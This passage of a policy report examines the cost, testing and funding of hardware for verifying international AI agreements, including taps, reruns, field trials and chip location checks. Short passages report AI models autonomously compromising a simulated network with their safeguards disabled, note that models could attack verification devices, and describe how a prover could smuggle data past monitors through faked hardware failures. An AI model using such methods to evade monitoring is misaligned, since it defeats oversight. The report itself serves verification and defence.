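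The agencies also don't have to publish their results or even trust each other's. Each government can test its own copies and refuse to sign until the developers change a part that worries it, without explaining how an attack would work. This protects a government from flaws that its own agency finds, but not from those that only the other agency finds.

Independent laboratories could test open designs and publish the results, and governments could then repeat the published attacks themselves. Longview strongly preferred projects that would make their results public. Independent laboratories generally have less money and time than an intelligence agency, and they cannot examine classified methods, so their work is most valuable for removing easily found flaws before governments begin their own tests.

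State testing can improve a device for everyone when agencies report the flaws they find, because other experts can reproduce a flaw and so do not have to trust whoever found it. But an agency's report that it found no flaws should do little to reassure a rival, who cannot reproduce the search or know whether the agency has described it honestly.

### Can AI make the testing cheap?

AI has recently made some strong software attacks much easier to carry out. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no route that the designers had deliberately left open.

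AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
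| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

At the median cost, a dozen GPT-6.2 Astra runs would total about $2,000. The half-year private attack on a network tap estimated above would cost about 500 times as much. Developers could therefore afford to attack the software in a tap or a control board every time they changed it.

The comparison favors the models. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A company network also offers many more ways in than a small device that only computes hashes. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. A private team using the public versions could not do this, and would probably need an arrangement with the AI company or a government institute.

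Results on real products are less dramatic. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on software and hardware systems with specific security goals. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, Elite. GPT-6.2 Astra may do better, but a state's best specialists would presumably work at or above the Elite level.

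Attackers also benefit when attacks are cheap. A device that withstood attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol might fall to a newer model, so developers would have to repeat the software tests after installation whenever a much stronger model appeared. Inspectors would also need a secure way to install repairs in devices that both governments had already approved.

Physical testing has not become cheap in the same way. AI can help a team choose where to look on a chip and interpret measurements, but someone still has to get the hardware, open it and connect the instruments. TEE.fail shows that some physical attacks need only inexpensive equipment once skilled researchers have worked them out. Attacks inside a chip still require a specialized laboratory. A failed attempt can also destroy the sample, whereas a failed software attack wastes only computing time.

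## What would a trial in a working data center take?

A first field trial would take about a year, roughly $3 million, and a data center operator willing to attach experimental devices to machines that earn money. Finding the operator may be harder than raising the money. Nvidia's location check covered about 100,000 chips by late November 2026, but as of early December, no device designed to verify an AI agreement had results on record from a working data center.

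### What a bench test misses

Hardware fails often in a large cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that at that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 hardware failures a day.

A chip failure can make an honest prover appear to be cheating. When a chip breaks, the cluster's software moves its work to other chips, which may change how the work is split and how many requests run together. A rerun has to reproduce those conditions exactly, so if the log omits any of them, the results may not match. The prover could also fake failures to send hidden messages. By choosing where to cut off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, it could send about 13 bits per failure, or roughly a kilobit a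 day at the expected failure rate. The verifier can detect an excess of failures only if it knows the normal rate.

Routine maintenance causes similar trouble. Operators update their software, but rerunning last month's traffic requires the version that was in use at the time. Technicians also open racks and replug cables, which a tamper sensor may not be able to distinguish from an attack.

Cooling matters because an enclosure or an extra card can block airflow, and AI chips slow down when they get too hot. A chip's temperature also affects how much power it draws for the same work. A power sensor calibrated in a cool laboratory may therefore give a wrong estimate of how much computing a crowded rack is doing.

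On a busy network, even a very low error rate would cause frequent failures. A 100-gigabit link can carry around 62 million small packets a second, so a tap that missed one in a million would miss about 60 every second, and each miss would spoil the hash for a whole group of packets. The gateway also holds traffic for 10 to 100 milliseconds to hide its timing. Someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice the delay, but an AI agent that made 1,000 requests one after another would be delayed by 10 to 100 seconds in total.

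Most bench tests also have only one user. The gateway design assumes that the data center answers requests to AI models, but a cloud company may also rent whole machines to customers who encrypt their own traffic. The company cannot read that traffic, so it cannot pass the text to a checking computer. It would have to obtain the customers' keys or move those customers to machines outside the trial.

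Finally, operators will object to some features that verifiers want. Network equipment often has a bypass that lets traffic through when a device loses power, without which a faulty $4,000 tap could take a $3 million rack offline. But a prover could use the bypass to send out whatever it liked by cutting the tap's power. The two sides might accept a bypass that works for only a few minutes and always leaves a record, but they would need to try it on a real network.

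### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What it would tell the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | Send the same requests to identical servers with and without the devices | How much computing power the operator gives up |
| Downtime | Count the minutes lost to each device, including repairs | Whether the devices can stay in the path of paid work |
| Share of traffic captured | Compare the tap's packet count with counters at both ends of the link | Whether the prover could keep work out of the verifier's sample |
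| False alarms | Rerun honest work and count the mismatches | How often an honest prover would face an accusation |
| Information leaked | Have testers on each side try to smuggle out a known file | Whether the prover can hide results or the verifier can steal secrets |
| Staff hours | Log installation, repairs and inspections separately | What a large deployment would cost to run |

The false alarm rate has to be very low. If one honest result in 10,000 fails to match, a round of 3,000 checks has a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. At one in a million, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the trial would need about 3 million honest reruns without a single mismatch.

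That many reruns would take little computing. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, an eight-chip server could rerun 3 million answers of 1,000 tokens each in just over two days. But mismatches probably cluster around failures, software updates and unusual loads, so the trial has to last for months to include enough of these events.

Making exact reruns possible may also slow the original work. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results whatever the batch size, supposedly with very little slowdown in a large production model. A trial could check whether the slowdown is also small for the host's customers.

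### One trial, from contract to report

The trial sketched here uses one rack of 72 AI chips and lasts a year.

1. **Contract, months 1 to 3.** The host, the trial team and an independent group of attackers choose one claim to test, such as that the rack runs only inference. They settle who pays for damage, who may disconnect a device in an emergency, and how they will publish bad results.
2. **Baseline, month 4.** The host runs the rack without any devices and records its speed, power use, failures and repairs.
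3. **Installation, month 5.** Technicians fit the devices during a planned maintenance window. For two weeks the taps only listen, so a faulty one cannot interrupt service. The gateway then goes into the path of the traffic.
4. **Honest running, months 6 to 8.** Everyone follows the rule, so every alarm is false. A rack this size would have only about three hardware failures in three months, so engineers also cause some by pulling cables, replacing parts and updating software.
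5. **Secret cheating, months 9 to 11.** On days unknown to the verifying team, the attackers start hidden training runs, falsify power readings or try to smuggle out a file. The verifying team has to say when they cheated. Artificial requests replace customers' work during this stage.
6. **Removal and report, month 12.** Technicians take the devices out and check that the rack has returned to its original speed. The team publishes every measure, including the violations it missed.

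A rough budget, for a host that already owns the rack, would be as follows.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trial staff | Six people for a year at $250,000 each | $1.50 million |
| Taps, sensors, enclosures and spares | Assumption | $0.20 million |
| Payment to the host for lost business | 72 chips for 90 days at an assumed $3 an hour each | $0.47 million |
| Independent attackers | The private attack on a tap estimated earlier | $1.00 million |
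| **Total** | | **$3.17 million** |

If the team had to buy the rack, the total would rise to at least $5.7 million, not counting electricity and space. A willing host would therefore save the project more than $2.5 million.

A trial on one rack would still reveal little about some problems of scale. Lucid Computing considers the hardest parts of moving from two servers to 100,000 chips to be the number of devices in the path of the traffic and making sure that technicians have installed each one correctly. A cluster that large has about 12,500 eight-chip servers. If each server had one such device, and each device failed once in 50 years on average, a small trial would probably have no failures, but the cluster would have about 250 a year. At two hours per server, installation alone would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of one person's work.

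### A nuclear precedent

Amodo names the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an inspiration for work on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, where the shock wave would crush it at a speed that revealed the size of the blast. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers.

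The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on the same explosions. Soviet scientists brought instruments to a test in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment was not the only reason, since political relations were also improving quickly.

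An AI trial could copy this arrangement. Each government would attach its own devices to the other's rack while the rack ran work whose contents both sides knew. Any disagreement between the readings would then point to a faulty device or method rather than a secret the host was keeping. Both sides would also learn what it is like to host a rival's equipment. An AI trial would need more time at the site because it would monitor a few months of ordinary operation instead of a single explosion.

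A 2014 exercise gives a rough idea of what a trial between two governments would cost. The organization that prepares inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty spent five weeks in Jordan rehearsing a search for a secret nuclear test. The exercise cost about $10 million, or three times the budget above. It covered a large area of desert and used many more people than a single rack would need, so a trial between two governments could cost less, though security and translation would make it more expensive than a private trial.

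### From one server to a whole facility

Before a field trial, developers need a testbed where they can open the hardware and break it. IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware a major bottleneck for building prototypes. The table lists IFP's August 2026 prices alongside two RAND estimates for secure data centers.

| Purchase | Price | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| One advanced AI server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Attaching and attacking single devices |
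| One rack-scale system | Over $3 million | Testing traffic among dozens of chips |
| An ideal prototyping cluster | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | Running several devices and teams at once |
| RAND's secure facility, proof of concept | $37 million to $50 million | Comparison only |
| RAND's secure facility, enterprise scale | $277 million to $345 million | Comparison only |

Even a testbed with a single server could use up a typical grant from the 2024 FlexHEG round, and the whole round would have paid for only one rack. Testers who are allowed to break hardware will also need spare parts.

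IFP wants a proposed consortium of government and industry to set up shared testbeds with hardware donated by AI companies and cloud providers. As the next step, IFP recommends a pilot verifiable data center to test whether the devices, used together, can check frontier AI work at a reasonable cost. It expects this to take a series of pilots but does not estimate their cost. The first pilot would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, since it would need at least as much hardware as a good prototyping cluster, plus separate computers for the reruns.

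RAND's cost figures are for a different kind of facility, so they are a poor estimate of this pilot's price. IFP takes them from RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan for protecting AI models from the most capable foreign governments. RAND's online summary describes the design but doesn't give a price. The facility would have strict internal partitions, one-way data links, and fixed software, and few people could enter.

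A verifiable data center has to send evidence to outsiders and let inspectors in. IFP warns that some verification devices could give spies, dishonest employees or the AI models themselves new ways to attack, and recommends building two separate clusters. RAND's facility would also use proven technology, while most verification devices still need development.

The two buildings would have some costs in common. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for the same level of protection, bases its physical rules on US rules for rooms that hold classified information, which cover walls, alarms, access, soundproofing and electromagnetic signals. A data center with a gateway would need many of these protections, because the prover could send data out by radio. But under a treaty the owner of the building is also the suspect, so the verifier would have to inspect walls and shielding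 that the owner had built. RAND's lower estimate, about nine times the FlexHEG round, is a rough guide to the cost of a small, specially built AI facility, but it could be too high or too low for verification.

### Why money does not guarantee access

A developer who can afford a rack may still be unable to test a device in a working data center, because the operator must consider four kinds of promises and risks.

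**Warranties** may not cover a server after someone has opened it or connected a probe to its circuits. A single broken server could then cost the host hundreds of thousands of dollars. A trial could use older machines with expired warranties, but the results might not apply to the newest ones.

**Customer contracts** usually promise reliable service and confidentiality. In the gateway design, the prover must keep all the data the tap has hashed for as long as the verification agreement requires. That could conflict with a promise to delete customers' data after 30 days, so a host might have to ask every affected customer for permission.

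**Trade secrets** are a concern even though the verifier receives only hashes. Cankaya notes that the traffic itself contains business secrets and customer data. People who install the taps would also see how the operator arranges its network, and power readings could reveal how busy its chips are. A company would be especially reluctant to reveal this to a competitor or a foreign government.

The building's insurance may exclude damage from experimental equipment. If a faulty device started a fire or shut down a neighboring customer's servers, the damage could cost far more than the trial.

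Money can remove some of these obstacles. A funder could promise to pay for damage, rent spare machines for affected customers, or buy the host new hardware in return for access to its old machines. A leaked trade secret is harder to compensate for, so the trial should start with artificial data and ordinary open models before it involves customers' work.

Operators accept trials that help their business. The company Emerald AI, whose software cuts a data center's power use when the electricity grid is under strain, has completed trials in Phoenix, Chicago and Britain. The investment news site BeBeez reported the company's claim that the British trial simulated more than 200 grid events and cut power use by up to 40 percent without affecting critical work. A data center that can do this is easier for grid operators to accept. Verification offers data center operators few comparable rewards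 today, apart from customers who will pay for proof of where and how their work runs.

Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* lets qualified researchers install monitoring equipment for free in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they publish what they learn. It is a good place to practice with power cables, network links, access rules and maintenance windows. But the program has only one cabinet and does not guarantee any AI chips, and Lucid warns that it is unsuitable for measuring workload patterns across a cluster.

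### Why cloud time is no substitute

Nvidia's five-year, $250 million pledge to British researchers is for cloud computing, not grants or hardware. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), Nvidia had not decided by October 15 which cloud companies would supply the computing.

The planned research covers the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defenses against threats in real settings. Oxford, University College London and Imperial College are taking part. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British startups in fields such as biology, forecasting and quantum computing. None of this is specifically for hardware verification, although a broad program could include some work on it.

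Cloud customers cannot open the machines they rent or attach devices to them, and most cloud companies forbid attacks on their systems. Researchers therefore cannot use rented cloud machines to test whether an enclosure detects drilling, since the test requires drilling into it.

Cloud time could still help with the software side of a trial. Researchers could run the same work thousands of times to see how often the results differ, or create examples of training and inference for a detector to tell apart. One rack of hardware would be a small addition to the pledge, costing about 6 percent of the pledge's average annual value. Retired servers that researchers were allowed to open might be more useful to this field than a much larger sum in cloud credit.

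### Trials that have happened or begun

Location checks are the furthest along. By late 2025, Nvidia had privately demonstrated a version that customers could choose to install, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software measures how long a chip takes to exchange signals with Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than a millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometers of the server. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, someone who copied the chip's cryptographic key could still reply from another location.

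Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported on November 30 that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered 100,000 chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is much better than the 100 to 500 kilometers that Longview asked for in 2025, but too coarse to detect a chip being moved across town.

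Nvidia now plans to make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI computing. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on December 3 that Nvidia will also send inspectors to their sites. By the end of November, Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start.

The main purpose of Nvidia's checks is to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia can require its customers to accept the checks because it sells them the chips. A rival government could not make the same demand of an American data center, so Nvidia's way of getting access would not work for a treaty.

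The technical case for location checks has improved since March 2026, when the American chip industry's association called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the rules, said Nvidia privately told him it could carry them out. The software has run on 100,000 chips, which shows that it can operate at scale. No public data appears to show how often it gets a chip's location wrong or whether it has found any smuggled chips.

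For devices meant to support agreements, the closest thing to a field trial is Lucid's testbed, with 16 H100 chips in a government-funded institute. The institute's operator has agreed to let the devices sit in the path of live work, access that most developers lack. The attackers testing the devices will write their own test plan without showing it to Lucid. They will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, flood the devices with traffic and physically tamper with them. Lucid has promised to publish the results even if they are bad, but as of early December 2026 none were on record.

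Lucid's design avoids one of the barriers described above, because it never copies or keeps the full traffic. It records measurements of the network and compares them with a signed list of the jobs the operator declared. Customers may find this easier to accept than a tap that requires the operator to store traffic. But the evidence is weaker, since a checking computer cannot rerun an answer from measurements alone. Lucid plans to develop reruns separately and have its partners' attackers test them.

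Amodo's progress report on the field, as Lucid summarizes it, clearly shows the need for such a trial. Amodo judged that secure computers for the reruns, checks on the installation of taps, and physical security were all behind schedule. Attacks on a system of reruns had not started.

The testbed may still leave an operator's main questions unanswered. Lucid's targets cover the accuracy of power readings, the detection of moved chips and excess network traffic, and repairs to serious security flaws, but they set no limits on slowdown, downtime or false alarms. At the failure rate Meta recorded, 16 chips would have only about four hardware failures in 18 months, too few to show how the devices would perform on a normal day in a large cluster.

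## Why have these steps gone without money?

Custom chips, state-level attacks on prototypes and field trials have been underfunded mainly because nobody is responsible for paying for them. Governments won't buy a device for verifying a treaty until they want the treaty, and no government agency has been responsible for preparing such a device in advance. It makes sense to hold off on funding a custom chip while its design may still change. That reason is much weaker for attacks on prototypes and small field trials, which help engineers choose a design.

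### No customer before a treaty

A company cannot sell a verification device until two governments agree to use it, and the governments may not negotiate seriously until they have seen a working device. IFP notes that in nuclear arms control, parties often would not enter an agreement until they could verify it. Investors therefore cannot tell when sales might begin. IFP considers the technology too far from commercialization for industry to develop alone.

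This explains why ordinary investors stay away, but governments often pay for things they may never use. The US government began paying for ways to verify a nuclear test ban four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force. Its military research agency ARPA, now called DARPA, started Project Vela in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear explosions. The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, days after the treaty took effect.

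Keeping the same option open for AI would be fairly cheap. In their IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple estimate that it would take around $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype of FlexHEG-style hardware and test it in realistic conditions. If the program was certain to succeed, a government that saw a one in 20 chance of wanting an agreement that depended on this hardware could justify the spending as long as the agreement was worth more than $600 million. That is a low threshold for a deal meant to prevent a dangerous race.

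AI companies could become customers earlier by making agreements with one another. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that they regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. But companies in one country are subject to the same courts, and IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without new technology. Such agreements would create work for auditors but much less demand for a device that can withstand a foreign intelligence agency.

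### Too large for donors, and nobody's job in government

A $30 million program would cost about 65 times the median grant in the 2024 FlexHEG round, so few donors in the field could have paid for it at the time. That explanation is weaker now, because Coefficient Giving's $160 million alignment grant shows that at least one philanthropic funder can afford such a program.

The sum needed has always been small for a government. The NSF has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, organizations that work on technical problems too expensive for a single university laboratory. A verification program costing $10 million a year would use about 7 percent of that money, and IFP points out that Congress would not have to appropriate more.

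Unclear responsibility is a bigger obstacle than price. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, DARPA develops technology for the military, the NSF funds basic science, and intelligence agencies watch foreign data centers. Diplomats would negotiate the treaty. Each could reasonably regard a verification device as someone else's job, which fits IFP's finding that no organization had a mandate to get the technology ready.

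### The owners of the hardware carry the risk

A cloud company that hosts a field trial risks outages and leaked secrets, while its competitors and every government would share the benefit of a working device. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia fears that any chip tracking would make overseas customers trust it less and so threaten its market share. Industry groups have asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passes a tracking law.

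Nvidia's conduct suggests that outside pressure can overcome this reluctance. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the company privately assured Representative Bill Foster that it could track chips, which went further than anything it had said in public. Its location tool was in wide use about 18 months after lawmakers introduced a tracking bill. The threat of a law probably helped, as did the company's interest in showing that it could control smuggling. Nobody is putting similar pressure on chipmakers to accept taps or reruns.

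The risk to owners also does not explain why nobody has paid for attacks on stand-alone devices, because a team can attack a network tap on its own bench without asking Nvidia or a data center for permission.

### Reports are easier to buy

One researcher's three-month report costs about $62,500 at the salary used in the earlier budgets, and the small custom chip would cost as much as 106 such reports. The chip is also harder for a funder to judge. A program officer can read a report in an afternoon and ask two experts whether it is right. A chip takes about three years and may not work when it comes back from the factory. If it fails, a funder without hardware engineers on staff will struggle to tell whether the team was careless or had bad luck.

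The grant record supports only part of this explanation. In the 2024 FlexHEG round, funders were willing to pay for hardware, but mostly in amounts that suit a bench prototype. A developer who finishes a prototype then has to ask for a much larger sum to have it tested against attacks or installed, and has little evidence to offer because neither has happened yet.

### The case for waiting

Donors have good reason to delay funding a custom chip. One who had bought a custom FlexHEG chip in 2024 would now own a part for a design that is no longer the Berkeley group's first choice, and the system the group preferred is still changing. But this uncertainty is a poor reason to delay a $420,000 gateway demonstration, which would help settle which design to use.

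AI hardware also changes quickly. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a guarantee processor designed for today's AI chips could arrive three generations late. Devices that plug into standard network links should stay usable for longer, because new servers still have to exchange data with older equipment.

Early hardware could also lock in the wrong design for years. To address this, Ammann and Dalrymple propose letting developers securely update a device's firmware after installation. An update can repair a flaw or change a rule, but it cannot add a missing sensor or make a slow processor fast enough.

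Ammann and Dalrymple expect the data centers that companies build over the next few years to hold most future AI hardware. If the devices are not ready in time, engineers will have to retrofit them into data centers that were not designed for them.

Another reason to wait is that inspectors may be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could prevent violations at declared data centers using cameras, power and network measurements, chip security features and reruns. Some of these tools are unfinished, but wherever doubt remained, inspectors could reliably fall back on having the chips switched off and confirming that they stayed off.

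Switching chips off is expensive. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed in the field trial budget, an idle cluster of 100,000 chips loses $7.2 million a day. Just over four days would cost as much as the whole $30 million program. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly say that reliable checks let permitted work continue, which lowers the cost of an agreement and makes governments more willing to sign it.

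In a comparison of eight proposals, the strongest challenge to spending on devices concerns secret data centers. The proposals give less attention to finding hidden sites than to monitoring known ones. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located the buildings that house only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

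An extra dollar might therefore do more good if spent on tracking chips than on making a custom one. But the money for the two does not always come from the same source. A philanthropist can pay for an attack on a network tap but cannot run spy satellites, and an intelligence agency already has a budget for finding foreign data centers.

Existing commercial technology gives funders another reason to wait. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) argues that existing confidential computing is probably enough to begin with. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated how to inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organizations. Harack would use such methods for ordinary commercial models but not for state secrets, because the methods were not designed to withstand a great power. Reaching that standard would take a few more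 years of research and engineering, so a government that starts only once a crisis arrives would be too late.

### Surveillance and coercion

Some people may not want these devices to exist. A device that lets a treaty partner learn what a data center is running could give a domestic security service the same information. If the device can also block unlicensed work, whoever issues the licenses has power over every owner. The fear of coercion has some basis, since four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches.

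Both objections to early verification hardware applied earlier to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but gave the authorities a way to recover the key, and the public distrusted its purpose. Its makers had also built a flawed design into silicon. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up the plan.

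The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, rejects the charge that location checks are spyware. The checks reveal a chip's approximate region, but not which models it is training or what data it is processing. Chip operators already collect more revealing information, including power use and temperature. This is a good defense of location checks, but not of a treaty device, which is meant to find out how somebody is using the chips.

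Designers can reduce the danger by building devices that only report. A tap that records hashes, for example, cannot switch off a chip or reveal a customer's conversation. But the prover still has to store the traffic itself, and its own government could order it to hand that traffic over. Secure updates are another risk, because the channel used for repairs could also deliver a new rule. Ammann and Dalrymple want the hardware to be open so that independent experts can look for hidden functions, but inspecting the current device would not show who will control later updates. These risks strengthen the case for paying attackers early to test whether a device reveals more than its designers promised.

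### What commercial buyers would pay for

Location checks have a buyer because restricted chips keep reaching China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced active routes for these chips through universities and Southeast Asia and examined the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer.

The Chip Security Act would turn this concern into a legal requirement. The bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On November 13, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill. Five days later, Rehman (2026) wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that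 negotiations were continuing and a final text was due in December. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Act has become law.

Even if the bill passes, it may create little demand for new hardware. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The requirement would take effect within a year of enactment and rely on "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment." Exporters would therefore buy what already exists, with no obligation to develop anything better. Rehman also notes that periodic audits need not be random, so a buyer could cheat by moving chips before the auditors arrived.

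The checks themselves are cheap and don't require a custom chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system based on signal delays would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the shortcomings of such checks have received too little attention. It recommends combining location signals with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers.

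IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. Export regulators mainly want to know the location and the user. An inference-only agreement depends on checks on use, which are harder to do and have fewer buyers.

Some businesses, such as Lucid Computing's customers, will pay for limited evidence of use, and the Gemini test showed that this evidence is useful to outside evaluators too. Ammann and Dalrymple compare today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers could not tell how worn a car was. The comparison also shows the limits of commercial demand. Dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back, but odometers remained useful because most buyers risked only the price of one car. A state that relied on a falsified record could lose much more.

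The table gives a rough judgment of how far existing demand could carry each part of a treaty system.

| Part | Likely buyers without a treaty | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks and chip registries | Export regulators and chipmakers | Enough accuracy to show that a chip has not moved across town |
| Signed records of which model ran | Regulated businesses and outside evaluators | Records that stay reliable when the operator can open the server |
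| Power sensors | Data center operators managing their energy use | Readings that the operator cannot falsify |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures | AI companies protecting their models from theft | Enclosures that a rival state can inspect |
| Taps with exact reruns | None evident | Nearly all the development |
| Separate processors that each state trusts | None evident | Domestic manufacture on both sides |
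| State-level attacks on the whole system | None evident | Tests from both the prover's and the verifier's side |

Commercial demand could pay for useful components but not for most of what would let rivals trust them. Commercial demand could also make trust harder to build. The Chinese government, like Nvidia, opposes location checks like those in the Chip Security Act, according to Transformer. It would have reason to distrust a treaty device developed from a tool for keeping American chips out of China.

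### New demand after July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately across the industry, and they wanted an international effort to develop them. An early version listed 1,171 names. By August 4, when Representative Josh Gottheimer backed the letter, his office put the number above 1,300.

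The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

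This was an important change because companies that would have to accept verification devices were now asking for tools of this general kind. But the signatories named no device, budget or deadline. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" now, only the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who want an option for later can easily put off paying for it. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

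Governments came closer to addressing the subject in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what both leaders called "super intelligence," with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, but some analysts valued the new working groups.

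The dialogue gives both governments a place to discuss verification, but it does not yet make either of them a buyer of verification devices. An incident channel relies on each side choosing to report, so it can operate without them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the talks, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A treaty with inspectors and monitoring devices could easily count as global governance.

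By early December 2026, little identifiable funding had followed apart from Lucid's seed round. Donors may have made private grants, and four months is a short time for a government to create a program. Philanthropic funders can move faster than governments, as Coefficient Giving's alignment grant showed.

The companies had resources to give. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, AMD and others contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, a US government program that applies AI to science, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Verification does not appear to be among the program's purposes. Credits cannot pay a chip factory, but the contribution was worth 80 times Ammann and Dalrymple's $30 million program, and the government had already created an organization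 to receive it.

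## Who could pay, and what should be bought first?

A philanthropic funder could start now by spending about $2.3 million to build a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts and have an independent team attack it. Engineers can begin designing a custom chip once the demonstration works, but should not send it to a factory until the team has finished its attack. Later stages need things donors find hard to supply, such as racks of AI chips, attackers from intelligence agencies and the cooperation of a second government. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has adopted or funded the larger programs proposed for this work.

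### The proposed consortium

IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) together with industry. Members from government, AI companies and philanthropy would first decide which claims about AI work they want to be able to check, and by when. The consortium would then plan the research, make grants to engineering teams, and organize testbeds, prizes and a pilot data center. It would also advise American diplomats on what could be verified under an agreement.

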